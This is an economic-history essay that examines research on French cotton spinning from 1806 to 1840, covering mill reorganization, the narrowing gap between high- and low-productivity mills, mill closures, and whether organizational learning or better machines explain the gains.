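# Reorganizing production after mechanization: evidence from French cotton spinning, 1806–1840

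## How cotton spinning moved from homes to factories

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing, has uses in many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Economists have repeatedly found that firms adopt such technologies slowly, even where the gain looks large, and that productivity across the economy takes years to rise after that. Robert Solow, a theorist of economic growth, complained of the delay in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

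One explanation for both facts is that a major technology often requires firms to reorganize production, changing where and how people work (the site, layout, division of labor, supervision and pay) as well as the machines. While nobody knows the right arrangement, most adopters will get it partly wrong. Their productivity should then be low on average and very uneven, and a cautious firm has a reason to wait and copy others. The idea is old and plausible but hard to test. *Technology adoption and productivity growth*, the authors' own summary on VoxEU, points out that standard data rarely show which technology a firm uses, and that firms often use old and new methods side by side. Firms that did well with the old method also tend to do well with the new one, which makes the two methods hard to compare. Field experiments avoid some of these problems by giving a technology to chosen firms,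 but they usually involve too few firms to show how productivity varies across an industry.

In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2020; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer studied French cotton spinning from 1806 to about 1840, after it had moved from homes to factories. This case avoids most of these obstacles. They found that early mills differed widely in productivity and that most later growth came from the disappearance of the least productive ones.

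Juhász and colleagues list cotton spinning alongside electricity, which is arguable, because its inventions opened the way to machines for wool, linen and silk, and because the modern factory system began with it. The machines themselves only spun fiber, but manufacturing at large adopted the spinning mills' way of running a plant, which is the subject of the reorganization hypothesis.

### From the wheel to the mule

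Spinning makes yarn by drawing out loose fiber and twisting it. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, describes how a woman did this at a wheel, which made one thread at a time. She fixed one end of a roving, a loose strand of cleaned and combed cotton, to a spindle. She drew her hand away to thin the strand, let the turning spindle twist it, wound the finished yarn onto the spindle and began again. Most spinners worked at home in the countryside for a merchant who supplied the cotton, collected and sold the yarn, and often owned the wheel. The merchant could not see how hard they worked, so he paid them by the piece.

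James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. A single wheel turned a row of upright spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out all the strands at once, where a spinner had drawn out one by hand. The first jennies had 12 spindles. Cottage models soon had 24, and workshop models commonly had 80. Allen's best guess is that a 24-spindle jenny tripled output per worker, though the wage evidence he relies on is consistent with anything from a doubling to a fourfold rise. A 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel seldom cost more than one shilling.

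Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew the fiber out between rollers and was heavy enough to need a water wheel. The throstle was a later version of it. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the rollers with the moving action of the jenny and could spin very fine yarn. As a result, the real price of the finest grade in Harley's British price series fell from 1,091 pence a pound in 1785 to 76 in 1800.

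The French data cover three vintages of spinning machine, from oldest to newest: the jenny, the water frame and the mule. French mills had all three in 1806. Inventors kept improving them, but the next type, the self-acting mule, did not spread until the 1840s, after the study period.

Cotton spinning moved into factories partly because a water wheel could not drive machines spread across many cottages. Owners also wanted to supervise the workers, because the machines were costly and complicated and one worker's lapse could hold up others. The jenny fits this account least well, since it was powered by hand and small models were used in English cottages. Yet by 1790, large jennies in workshops had replaced the small ones in Britain. Allen says only that the workshops were cheaper, while Juhász and colleagues, following the historian Michael Huberman, stress the need for supervision.

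France was slow to adopt the spinning jenny. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. Allen attributes the difference to French labor being cheap relative to machinery. On his central assumptions, a cottage jenny returned 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, when other investments returned around 15%. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese add that market size mattered, because a labor-saving machine was profitable only if sales grew enough to cover its upfront cost, and for some time only English sales did. Either account could explain slow adoption even if firms had no difficulty organizing mills. The French case is therefore better evidence on why gains arrive late after firms have the machines than on why firms wait to buy them.

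### What a mill owner had to work out

Some types of factory existed before cotton mills. In *The Textile Factory Before Arkwright*, Chapman (1974) examined insurance records for eighteenth-century British textile works and concluded that the modern factory was distinguished by its design for flow production, rather than by its size, power source or supervision. In flow production, machines stand in sequence and material passes continuously from one specialized step to the next. Earlier works had gathered several batch processes under one roof without linking them. According to Historic England, the public heritage body, Arkwright built his first water-powered spinning mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771 and a larger one in 1776–77.

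Flow production made the mill's floor plan important. The preparatory machines had to keep pace with the spinning machines, or one set stood idle. Mules stood back to back in pairs, and one worker operated two of them alternately, so the building had to be wide enough for the pair and the worker's path. The width was hard to change after the mill was built.

The power then had to reach every machine on every floor. Murrays' Mills in Manchester, built between 1798 and 1806, had 84,000 mule spindles and employed 1,300 workers. According to the Mills Archive, upright shafts there drove horizontal line shafts carried on slender cast-iron columns. Chapman estimated in earlier work that only a handful of British millwrights had the experience to build such gearing.

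The machines shook the building, so builders tied the floor beams to the masonry with iron rods and plates to keep the walls from coming apart. Spinners also needed light. Daylight had to reach the spindles, which limited how wide the floors could be, and gas lamps could ignite the cotton dust in the air.

Mill builders were slow to find good designs, as their attempts to protect mills from fire show. In the 1790s, British builders began to replace exposed timber with cast iron and brick. Several of these "fireproof" mills collapsed before engineers had perfected the iron beams, according to the architectural guide Looking at Buildings. The iron also buckled in a fire sooner than a thick wooden post would burn through. American builders returned to heavy timber in the 1820s, in what they called slow-burning mills. French owners tended to build lower, more spread-out mills. Copying existing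 mills helped, but it also repeated their mistakes. British owners kept using Arkwright's layout even though they knew it ventilated badly.

Setting pay was also difficult. In a continuous line, the machinery set the speed and nobody could tell how much of the yarn was due to one person, so the old piece rate stopped making sense. An hourly wage left the owner to judge effort he could hardly observe, such as how fast a spinner mended broken threads or cleaned a mule. Idleness had also become expensive. The manufacturer Henry Ashworth reckoned that a hand who leaves the mill idles £100,000 of capital, compared with eighteen pence for a laborer who puts down his spade.

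Owners tried several ways of managing factory workers. Many British firms began with severe penalties for small offenses and had very high turnover. Some replaced men with women, whom they expected to be easier to discipline. Some paid a whole team and let its members divide the money. Others hired entire families and paid each family by the piece. Around 1830 the British industry settled on efficiency wages, which are set above the going rate so that workers have something to lose if they are fired. Huberman estimates that the search took two generations.

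The historian Sidney Pollard gives about the same date for the buildings. He writes that by about 1830 the internal layout of British cotton mills was so settled that only a few leading owners still needed to be original.

### Why France could not copy Britain

The French survey of 1806 came a quarter of a century before Pollard's date, so the British industry that French founders looked to was still experimenting. Britain banned the export of the machines until 1843 and forbade its engineers and skilled workers to emigrate, but French workshops built all three vintages from British blueprints, and people throughout the country knew of them. A founder could therefore buy a mule in France, but not a proven plan for the mill around it, because much of that knowledge was unwritten and held by people who had built one. The first book on managing a cotton factory did not come out until 1835.

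British solutions did not always suit French conditions. France had little coal and plenty of running water, so most of its mills kept using water power, and many stayed in the countryside. Rural mills had room for lower buildings, which reduced the danger of fire. British owners in crowded, steam-powered towns mostly lacked that option.

Some knowledge did spread. Local backers in Toulouse defied the British ban and recruited English engineers to build a spinning plant. After the plant was built, other owners nearby hired some of the engineers, and some set up their own mills. At Amiens, a government bureau paid for an English machine-builder to equip one firm on condition that the firm share its techniques, and mill owners from the surrounding region of Picardy came to study them. These are anecdotes, but in both, the know-how moved with people and over short distances.

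### What makes the case a usable test

The move out of the home makes adopters of machine spinning easy to identify. Hand spinners worked in cottages and machine spinners in plants, so every plant in the spinning survey is an adopter and has also reorganized. A few entries in the original returns mentioned hand wheels, and a few merchants had placed jennies in workers' homes, but excluding these cases removed only 43 of the 626 entries.

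The founders' backgrounds help show whether skill at the old method carried over to the new. The historian Serge Chassagne collected the occupations of 148 people who owned mechanized spinning works between 1785 and 1815. Traders, bankers and commercial employees made up 62% of them, workers and mechanics 11%, and industrialists, mostly from cotton printing, just under 10%. Juhász and colleagues infer that productivity under the two methods was largely unrelated. They concede that the sample probably leans towards larger, better-known mills. Most of the traders were also cloth merchants, some of whom may have dealt with home spinners. Still, buying yarn is poor training for laying out a mill, and hardly any founders came from another industry that already worked in plants.

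To separate the effect of reorganization from other changes in France between 1806 and 1840, such as the end of a long war, the study compares cotton spinning with metallurgy and paper milling. Both industries had operated in plants for centuries, metallurgy because furnaces were expensive and paper milling because crushing rags into pulp took water power. As a result, their methods were already settled. The *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work, had many plates on how to lay out and run such works, and in 1794 three-quarters of French paper mills listed the same specialist, the coucher, among their workers.

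Paper milling and metallurgy also adopted important new technology during the period. French paper mills began adopting the Fourdrinier machine in the 1820s. It formed paper in a continuous roll, whereas skilled workers had previously made each sheet by hand. Mills typically rebuilt the two sections that housed the new equipment and kept their other buildings. In metallurgy, producers switched from charcoal to coal, mostly by modifying or replacing furnaces inside existing works. Workers in both industries needed retraining, but the plants kept their layout.

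Metallurgy is the less tidy comparison because switching to coal involved much more than a change of fuel. Coal furnaces were somewhat larger and came with a shift from water to steam power, and some firms built new works to be near coal. Still, this was far less than inventing the plant from scratch. Metallurgy and paper were also inventive industries. Among 146 categories of British patents, spinning ranked third, metallurgy ninth and paper twenty-first, though the spinning figure includes every textile fiber.

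The data come from the French state, which surveyed the three industries separately around 1800 and took its first full manufacturing census in 1839–47. Juhász and colleagues call the two periods "1800" and "1840".

| Industry | Early survey | Plants in early survey | Average workers per plant, early survey | Plants in the census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 1806 | 340 | 64 | 528 |
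| Metallurgy | 1811 | 470 | 23 | 896 |
| Paper milling | 1794 | 520 | 13 | 347 |

The government in Paris sent standard questionnaires to the prefects, who ran the *départements*, and local officials found the plants and checked the answers. The data were collected for statistics rather than taxation, so owners had less reason to hide output. For the spinning survey, 107 of 109 prefects replied. Their returns list each mill's workers, machines by vintage, weight and fineness of yarn, owner, location and founding date. The median mill was three years old, so the survey took place close to the start of large-scale adoption.

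The early surveys span seventeen years of revolution and war, so the data labeled "1800" reflect different economic conditions in different industries. The census may also have missed plants with fewer than ten workers. That could matter for spinning, where about a tenth of the 1806 mills had four workers or fewer. If these tiny mills were also the least productive, leaving them out of the census would make it look as if the least productive mills had disappeared. Juhász and colleagues repeated the analysis using only plants with at least ten workers in both periods, and their main results held.

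## How productivity differed between mills, and how the gap closed

Juhász and colleagues measured labor productivity, or output per worker, as the natural logarithm of revenue per worker, after adjusting for changes in the general price level. They chose this measure because they could calculate it for three industries in two periods. The census of 1839–47 gives each plant's revenue but not the quantity it produced. The early surveys give quantities but not revenue, so the researchers estimated early revenue by multiplying quantities by prices.

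### Estimating early revenue and employment

The spinning returns needed the least work because they already gave each mill's number of workers and the weight of its yarn. They also gave the lowest and highest "count" the mill produced. Count measures fineness, and finer yarn has a higher count and sold for more. Juhász and colleagues took the midpoint of the two counts and looked up its price in a government schedule. Most mills spun fairly coarse yarn. The middle half of mills had average counts between 20 and 47.5, while fine yarn starts at about 100.

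Ironworks listed their output by product, such as pig iron or steel, but only some gave prices, so every plant's output had to be valued at the average price for each product. Workers were harder to count because many ironworks had "external" workers, who carted goods or gathered charcoal away from the site. The later census probably left these workers out. About 40% of the works gave a separate figure for internal workers, and the number for the rest is an estimate based on similar plants.

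Paper mills reported no prices in 1794, so Juhász and colleagues valued their output at an average price from the *Tableaux du Maximum*, lists that the revolutionary government compiled to cap prices. Many mills also counted only their men. To estimate total employment, the researchers multiplied the number of men by 2.29, the ratio of all workers to men in the later census. The ratio was 2.11 in the 18 mills that reported both numbers in 1794. An error in the multiplier matters little, because it changes productivity by the same proportion in every mill that counted only men.

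The single paper price is a bigger problem because it removes any price differences between mills in 1794, while the census revenues include them. Early paper mills may therefore look more alike than they were, which could hide a later narrowing like the one in spinning. For metallurgy, Juhász and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the works that reported their own prices, and the pattern held. The 1794 survey does not allow the same check for paper.

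### The gap between the best and worst mills

Average productivity rose by about 128% in spinning, 98% in metallurgy and 39% in paper milling. The reported increases of 82%, 68% and 33% are in log points, which are differences in natural logarithms multiplied by 100. Log points are close to percentages for small increases but well below them for large ones. The spinning figure is an annual rate of 2.42 multiplied by 34 years, which converts to a 128% increase (e^0.823 ≈ 2.28).

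These averages depend heavily on the price index. In the 2021 version of the study, Juhász and colleagues put the index at 1.25 for 1806, 1.68 for 1811 and 0.88 for 1840. Adjusting for the fall in prices adds about 65 of the 68 log points of growth reported for metallurgy, measured from 1811, and 35 of the 82 for spinning, measured from 1806. In paper, with an index of 1.18 for the early figures, it adds 29 of the 33. Without this adjustment, revenue per worker hardly rose in metallurgy and paper. But an error in the index would shift every plant in an industry by the same amount, leaving the differences between plants unchanged. Those differences are therefore much better evidence than the ranking of the three averages.

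Productivity differed very widely between spinning mills in 1806. The usual measure is the gap between the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of mills exceed, and the 10th, the level that only a tenth fall below. Juhász and colleagues found a gap of 2.17 in logs, so a mill at the 90th percentile earned about 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the gap had fallen to 1.17, a ratio of 3.2. For comparison, the average ratio within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries was about 4 in 1977.

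The next table gives annual productivity growth at three points in each distribution, with the total increase over the period in brackets.

| Industry and period | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, 1806–40 | 3.9% (3.8-fold) | 2.2% (2.1-fold) | 1.0% (1.4-fold) |
| Metallurgy, 1811–40 | 2.2% (1.9-fold) | 2.0% (1.8-fold) | 3.0% (2.4-fold) |
| Paper milling, 1794–1840 | 0.7% (1.4-fold) | 0.8% (1.5-fold) | 0.5% (1.3-fold) |

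These figures compare positions in the productivity ranking, and the mill at a given position usually differed between the two periods. In spinning, productivity growth was concentrated at the lower end of the distribution, a pattern that Juhász and colleagues call "lower-tail bias". If the whole distribution had risen only as much as the 90th percentile, average productivity would have grown by about 34 log points. The other 48 log points of growth came from the rest of the distribution catching up with the top.

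The whole productivity distribution narrowed, not just the lower tail, though the change was greatest at the bottom. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank by 99 log points, about 57 below the median and 41 above it. The other two industries did not show this pattern. In paper, productivity growth was fairly even across the distribution. In metallurgy it was fastest at the top, although the estimate for the bottom is too imprecise to establish that the gap widened.

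### Old mills closed and better ones opened

To find out whether the weak mills of 1806 had improved or closed, Juhász and colleagues linked plants between the early surveys and the census. They counted a plant as a survivor if the census listed one in the same industry and commune (the smallest French administrative unit) under the same or a very similar owner's name. They also counted a plant if it had been the only one of its kind in the commune and the commune still had at least one in 1840. This second rule was meant to catch plants that had changed owners. Few places in a commune had a stream fast enough to drive a mill, so a later mill probably stood on the same site.

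Only 5% of the spinning mills, about 17 of 340, survived. Survival rates are not directly comparable across industries because they cover periods ranging from 29 to 46 years. If a constant share of plants closed each year, that share is 1 − S^(1/T), where S is the proportion that survived and T is the number of years.

| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, all plants | 5% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
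| Implied yearly exit | 8.4% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Survived, communes with one plant | 13% | 52.5% | 24.6% |
| Implied yearly exit | 5.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

About 97% of the 528 spinning mills in the census had no match in 1806, so improvement within surviving mills cannot explain much of the growth.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Juhász and colleagues found that the spinning mills that closed had been, on average, 53 log points (about 41%) less productive in 1806 than those that survived. In metallurgy and paper, the difference was under 20 log points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many productive spinning mills closed too. The top tenth in 1806 contained 34 mills, and only 17 spinning mills survived in total, so at least half of the top tenth closed. Closures alone would not have narrowed the gap if the new mills had varied as much in productivity as the old ones. An explanation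 must therefore also account for why so few mills founded after 1806 were as unproductive as the worst of the first generation.

The survival rates are rough. Matching by owner misses mills that were sold, and matching by location can mistake a new mill elsewhere in the commune for an old one. The location rule applies only in communes with a single plant, which had 26% of spinning mills but 69% of ironworks, and this by itself lowers the overall survival rate for spinning. In communes with several plants, where only the owner's name counted, the published figures imply matches for about 2% of spinning mills, 5% of ironworks and 3% of paper mills. Almost all the difference between the industries therefore comes from communes with one plant, and the lower half of the table is the fairer comparison. Spinning mills still closed about twice as fast as paper mills there.

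Juhász and colleagues checked the location rule in two ways. Only 6% of communes with a single spinning mill had gained more by 1840, which suggests that suitable sites were scarce. For metallurgy, they compared their survival rate for 1811–40 with the rate in a historian's record of works between 1788 and 1811. Theirs was at most half as high, so the rule does not seem to produce too many matches.

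The survival rates also changed between versions of the study. In the 2021 version, they were 7.5% for spinning, 34% for metallurgy and 9% for paper. For communes with a single spinning mill, the rate rose from 6.5% to 13% in the 2023 revision. Much of this increase is probably due to a change of definition, since the earlier version excluded communes that had gained additional mills and the later one apparently includes them. So few mills survived that reclassifying a handful changes the rate considerably. In both versions, though, more than nine in ten spinning mills closed, and spinning had the lowest survival rate of the three industries.

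The high exit rate in spinning may partly reflect the industry's age. Spinning was a young industry in 1806, and new businesses generally fail more often than established ones. The exit rate is therefore weaker evidence of a problem specific to spinning than the change in the productivity distribution is.

### Other explanations for the narrowing

The gap did not close in the same way in metallurgy and paper, so the more serious alternative explanations are those that could have affected spinning differently. Juhász and colleagues tested several by repeating the percentile analysis with other data or added controls. The table gives their 2021 results for spinning, and they report the same general pattern in the 2023 revision. The last column is the difference between the two growth rates, multiplied by 34 years.

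| Version of the analysis | Yearly growth, 10th percentile | Yearly growth, 90th percentile | Narrowing (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 3.9% | 1.0% | 99 |
| One price for all yarn | 3.4% | 1.6% | 60 |
| Total factor productivity | 3.2% | 2.3% | 31 |
| Only plants with 10 or more workers | 3.9% | 0.3% | 123 |
| No plants with spinning jennies | 3.2% | 0.4% | 95 |
| Comparison within regions | 2.9% | 1.7% | 44 |
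| Control for market access | 4.0% | 1.3% | 93 |

A mill could look unproductive in 1806 because it spun cheap yarn. When Juhász and colleagues valued all yarn from that year at one price, the narrowing of the productivity gap between mills fell from 99 to 60 log points. This is a reduction of two-fifths, though they call it slight. The remaining 60 points are substantial, and this version is the fairer comparison with paper milling, where the early figures also rest on a single price. However, they could not remove the effect of yarn quality from the 1840 revenues, because the census has no information on quality.

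The gap between mills narrowed less when productivity is measured as total factor productivity, which is the revenue not explained by a mill's number of workers and spindles. The data for this measure exist only for spinning. The 10th percentile still grew faster than the 90th, but the gap narrowed by less than a third as much as in the main result.

Recording errors could explain some of the narrowing. The early returns were handwritten, and the central government never cleaned them as it did the census. Random errors in the 1806 figures would exaggerate the differences between mills, so their absence in 1840 would look like a narrowing on both sides of the median. The best argument against this explanation is that the early returns for metallurgy and paper were equally raw, yet the gap did not close much in those industries. However, the use of average prices there may have hidden some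 of the errors.

The 1840 figures use census revenues, which reflect the prices each mill charged, while the 1806 figures use standard prices. If more productive mills charged higher markups over cost, the measured 1840 productivity gap would be too wide, and the true gap would have narrowed more than the figures show. Juhász and colleagues rely on this argument without data on French markups. It would fail if the least productive mills had the highest markups, for example because they faced no local competition.

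**Small workshops.** The census may have missed the smallest spinning plants, which may also have been workshops with little in common with a powered mill. Leaving out every plant below ten workers increases the narrowing to 123 log points. Leaving out the 76 plants that used hand-powered jennies barely changes it, nor does controlling for the number of workers. These are the strongest checks in the set because they remove the plants in question directly, and they make it very unlikely that the result comes from tiny workshops dropping out of the data.

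Mills in some parts of France had better streams, suppliers or access to raw cotton, so Juhász and colleagues controlled for 22 regions. With this control, the gap narrowed by 44 log points, less than half as much as in the main result, though productivity still grew almost twice as fast at the bottom as at the top. Regional differences therefore account for a good part of the narrowing. Some of that part may be due to learning, because engineers and mill owners passed on know-how locally. The control removes the effects of this local learning along with those of the other local advantages, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

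Unproductive mills may have lasted until 1806 only because distance and internal trade barriers protected them. The Revolution abolished the barriers, and railways began to reduce transport costs in the late 1820s. As markets became more integrated, stronger competition could have narrowed the productivity gap by forcing the worst mills to close, even if nobody had learned to run a mill better.

Juhász and colleagues answer that cotton already had a wide market. In trade data from 1794, the top third of *départements* sold cotton textiles to 30 or more districts, while the top tenth sold iron to only seven districts and paper to six. They infer that cotton had less to gain from further integration. The evidence is indirect because the data cover textiles in general and come from before most of the mills existed. Cotton could also have gained more from cheaper transport even though its market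 was already wider.

The other check controls for market access and leaves 93 of the 99 log points. But the 2021 measure uses city populations in 1800, weighted by distance, so it captures how close a mill was to customers and is a poor guide to how much competition increased afterwards. The 2023 revision adds access to European and overseas markets, with a similar result. Competition remains a plausible part of the explanation, and it is compatible with learning, because a badly planned mill closes sooner when a better one can undercut it.

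Napoleon's blockade of British trade from 1806 to 1814 protected mills in the north of France more than those in the south. It began in the year of the spinning survey, so it could hardly have produced the wide gap between mills, but it could have affected how the gap closed. When Juhász and colleagues split the mills into a northern and a southern half, the two productivity distributions looked very similar, and the least productive mills disappeared from both. This is good evidence that the uneven protection did not cause the narrowing. Juhász and colleagues also found no association between mill productivity and either conscription or battles on French soil during the Napoleonic Wars.

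The blockade probably affected which mills survived. In the 2021 version, 11% of northern spinning mills lasted until 1840, compared with only 4% of southern ones. The northern figure implies that 6.3% of spinning mills closed each year where protection was greatest, only slightly more than the 5.1% of paper mills in the same version.

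## Whether mills were learning organization or getting better machines

Almost all the spinning mills in the 1840 census had opened after 1806, and few were as unproductive as the worst mills of 1806. Their founders may have known better how to lay out and run a mill, the explanation Juhász and colleagues favor, or they may simply have bought better machines. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both would have given later mills an advantage.

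### How one weak task can hold back a mill

Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to show how poor knowledge of organization could produce many very unproductive mills. Running a mill involves several tasks, such as planning the building, supplying power and managing workers. In the model, each new mill is assigned a random efficiency at each task. The tasks are complementary, so doing one well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

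Suppose a mill's efficiencies in three tasks are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. If strength in one task could fully offset weakness in another, the mill's overall efficiency would be the ordinary average, 0.7. With complementary tasks it is closer to the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values:

3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54

Raising one of the 0.9s to 1 would increase the result only to 0.55, while raising the 0.3 to 0.6 would increase it to 0.77. One bad draw is therefore enough to put a mill near the bottom, and only mills with good draws in every task reach the top. In the 2021 version of the model, Juhász and colleagues chose a degree of complementarity that gives exactly this formula when a mill uses equal amounts of each input.

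In the 2023 version, unproductive mills disappear in two ways. The worst close. Among the rest, owners of mills below a certain level of productivity stop producing for a while, giving up some profit, and look for a better mill to copy, an idea from the economists Perla and Tonetti. Each meets the owner of a more productive mill at random and adopts that mill's methods. The best mills have nobody better to copy, so the top of the productivity distribution stays where it was.

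About 95% of the 1806 mills had closed by 1840, so copying among surviving mills fits French spinning poorly. If mills improved through learning, the founders of new mills must have done most of the learning, which the 2021 model suits better. That model assumes only that the lowest possible draw rises over time from 0 to 0.3, while the highest stays at 1. This assumption builds the improvement into the model, so the result shows only that learning could have produced the observed pattern.

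Juhász and colleagues also point out that the random draws could represent technology as well as organization, and they call the model "agnostic" about the distinction. In the model, poor machines have the same effect as a poor floor plan, so the case for organization rests on other evidence.

### Mill buildings became more alike

The most direct evidence comes from building dimensions that Chassagne collected for 59 French cotton mills. Juhász and colleagues compared the 29 mills known to have opened before 1820 with the 29 known to have opened later; the remaining mill has no known opening date. They compared the number of floors and the "squareness" of the buildings, which is the short side divided by the long side, so a square building scores 1.

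The early mills varied widely, with up to seven floors and squareness ranging from 0.1 to 1. The later mills clustered around three floors and a squareness of 0.5. Both changes had practical reasons, since tall mills were a fire hazard and an oblong building suited the layout of the machines better than a square one.

Trial and error followed by copying would produce this pattern, but 29 mills in each period is a small sample. It is also unrepresentative, because the records of large, important mills were more likely to survive. Juhász and colleagues argue that the sample therefore probably understates the early variety, since it will have missed many failed designs. That is plausible, but it could also have missed unusual designs among the later mills.

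The building records don't include output, so they cannot show whether mills with the common later design were more productive. As a proxy, Juhász and colleagues looked at which mills lasted until the 1840 census. They estimate that mills were most likely to survive with about 3.7 floors and a squareness of 0.5, close to the design the industry settled on. Survival is a rough proxy because it also depends on when a mill opened. A mill that opened in 1830 had to last only about a decade, and later mills were more likely to have this design, so any comparison of survival has to allow for age.

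Machines also helped determine the shape of the building, so buildings could have converged because machines did. Pollard thought that by 1830 a British cotton mill was "closely circumscribed by its standard machinery".

Evidence on the management of workers is more limited. Juhász and colleagues found that, after adjusting for employment, strikes were about 30% more frequent in textiles than in metallurgy and paper milling. They treat this finding with caution because strikes can have other causes.

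### Mills near a top mill did better

If owners learned from one another, mills close to a very productive one should have done better than mills farther away. To test this, Juhász and colleagues measured how far each mill outside the top tenth for productivity was from the nearest mill in the top tenth. They compared mills within the same *département*, so that broad differences between parts of France would not affect the result.

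In 1806, mills one standard deviation farther from a top mill were 0.84 standard deviations less productive. By 1840 the association was less than a fifth as strong. Even in the early surveys, the association in metallurgy and paper milling was less than a third as strong as in spinning. In the 2021 version, the median spinning mill was 68 kilometers from the nearest top mill, so learning from one would often have required a deliberate visit or hiring someone who had worked there.

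A good location could also explain the association, because whatever helped a top mill might have helped its neighbors. Juhász and colleagues checked this with a placebo test that measured the distance from each 1806 mill to the nearest top mill of 1840. If lasting local advantages explained the result, mills near these later sites should already have been more productive in 1806. The association was close to zero, at −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.46. This rules out an effect as large as 0.84, but not a moderate one. Controlling for streams, coal, forests or the amount of spinning nearby made little difference to the main result.

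The association could also arise because capable founders chose to build near successful mills. The 2021 version therefore includes a test using only the 175 mills that opened before their nearest top mill did. The association falls by half, to 0.43, but remains statistically significant.

This check makes the distance result less useful as evidence about mill design, because a mill could not have copied its building from a neighbor that opened later. If its owner learned anything from that neighbor, it was probably something he could still change, such as how to manage workers or run the machines. The result is reasonable evidence that know-how spread locally, but Juhász and colleagues do not call it causal, and they accept that it cannot separate knowledge of organization from knowledge of the technology. At Amiens the two spread together. The visiting mill owners studied both the machines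 and the processes, and local workers later improved the machines.

### New mills were more productive than older ones

Comparing mills by age gives further evidence of what kind of learning mattered. If mills improved mainly through practice with their machines, the older ones should have been more productive. But if the industry was still working out how to design a mill, the newest should have been more productive, because their founders had more examples to learn from, while earlier founders were stuck with buildings that were expensive to change.

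Juhász and colleagues found that in 1806, mills below the median age of three years were 57.5 log points more productive than the rest. They report this as 58%, but it converts to 78%. Some of the weakest older mills had probably closed by then, which would have narrowed the gap by raising the average productivity of the older mills that remained. Practice with the machines is therefore unlikely to have been the main source of improvement.

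The advantage of newer mills seems to have disappeared by 1840, but the test for that year is much weaker. The census did not record when mills opened, so in the 2021 version Juhász and colleagues compared all the mills that had opened since 1806 with the few that had survived from that year. The newer group was about 5% less productive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the newer mills could have been 30 years old, and the survivors had been among the better mills of their generation. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a mill that opened in 1838 was more productive than one that opened in 1828.

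In metallurgy, ironworks that had opened between 1788 and 1811 were 23 log points more productive than older ones, but the difference shrank to an insignificant 10 log points after controlling for size. This also suggests that spinning was unusual, although a "young" ironworks could be over 20 years old, whereas a "young" spinning mill was less than three.

A bigger problem is that a new mill usually had newer machines as well as a newer building. Better machines would produce the same age pattern as better design. Juhász and colleagues therefore repeated the 1806 comparison, adding controls for several features of the mills one at a time.

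| Control added | Advantage of young mills (log points) | Advantage in percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 78% |
| Number of workers | 60.8 | 84% |
| Spindles per worker | 53.4 | 71% |
| Whether the mill used jennies | 54.3 | 72% |
| Whether it used water frames or throstles | 57.5 | 78% |
| Whether it used mules | 49.3 | 64% |
| Yarn quality (2021 version only) | 37.4 | 45% |

Controlling for yarn quality makes by far the largest difference, and the 2023 table leaves this control out. Mules were well suited to fine yarn, so the control may partly reflect better machines. It could also remove some of the effect of good organization, if well-run mills were better at spinning fine yarn.

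In 2021, Juhász and colleagues explained that they did not include all the controls together because the controls were too closely related. That close relationship would make it hard to tell which control mattered, but it would not bias the estimate for young mills. Including them all would have shown how much of the young mills' advantage remained.

### How much the machines improved

The type of machine clearly mattered in 1806. Mills with jennies were 63 log points (47%) less productive than mills without them, after allowing for age. Mills with mules were 48 log points (62%) more productive than mills without them. Each gap is about as large as the one between young and old mills.

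Machines of the same type also improved a great deal, at least in Britain. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) estimated yarn output per worker from 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery, along with technical manuals and other records. The table gives their results in hanks of 840 yards per worker per day. A hand spinner in the 1760s produced about 8.

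| Machine | 1770s | 1790s | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 26 | 74 | – |
| Water frame, later throstle | 51 | 92 | 761 |
| Mule | 40 | 141 | 828 |

The first machines multiplied output per worker by three to six. Later improvements multiplied it by a further 15 for the water frame and throstle, and by about 20 for the mule. The later improvements therefore brought a larger gain than the switch from hand spinning. Maw and colleagues describe their sources as fragmentary, but the difference is too large for moderate errors to reverse.

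On the mule, output per worker rose almost sixfold between the 1790s and the early 1830s. The average machine had 76% more spindles, each worker handled 39% more machines, and each spindle produced 140% more yarn, mainly because the machines ran faster. Some of this was organizational, since by the 1830s one spinner typically ran two mules, with two children to mend broken threads. Maw and colleagues credit "technical and organizational improvements" together.

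*Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a newer study of the business records of fourteen firms, finds that output per worker and per spindle among mule spinners grew fastest between 1790 and 1815. If French workshops kept up with British improvements, a founder who bought mules in 1805 would have had noticeably better ones than a founder who bought them in 1798. Better machines could therefore explain part of the young French mills' advantage, even if mill design had not improved.

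The British evidence also raises doubts about the model's assumption that the best mills did not improve. In France, revenue per worker at the 90th percentile rose only 1.4-fold between 1806 and 1840. But Juhász and colleagues adjusted revenue for the general price level rather than for the price of yarn. If yarn became cheaper relative to other goods, yarn output per worker rose faster than this adjusted revenue. In Britain, the inflation-adjusted value that spinning added to raw cotton fell again in the 1820s. A similar fall across all French mills would leave the narrowing unchanged, but it could hide a large improvement in the best mills' machines.

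### How well the machine explanation holds up

Juhász and colleagues give several arguments against the explanation that mills were getting better machines. The gap narrowed almost as much without the 76 mills that used jennies, so the disappearance of the oldest type of machine cannot explain the result. But this check does not account for differences among mules. In Britain before 1800, mules with 56 or 64 spindles were sold alongside mules with over 300, and by 1800 those with fewer than 100 were obsolete. If small mules disappeared from France somewhat later, many of the least productive mills could have disappeared with them.

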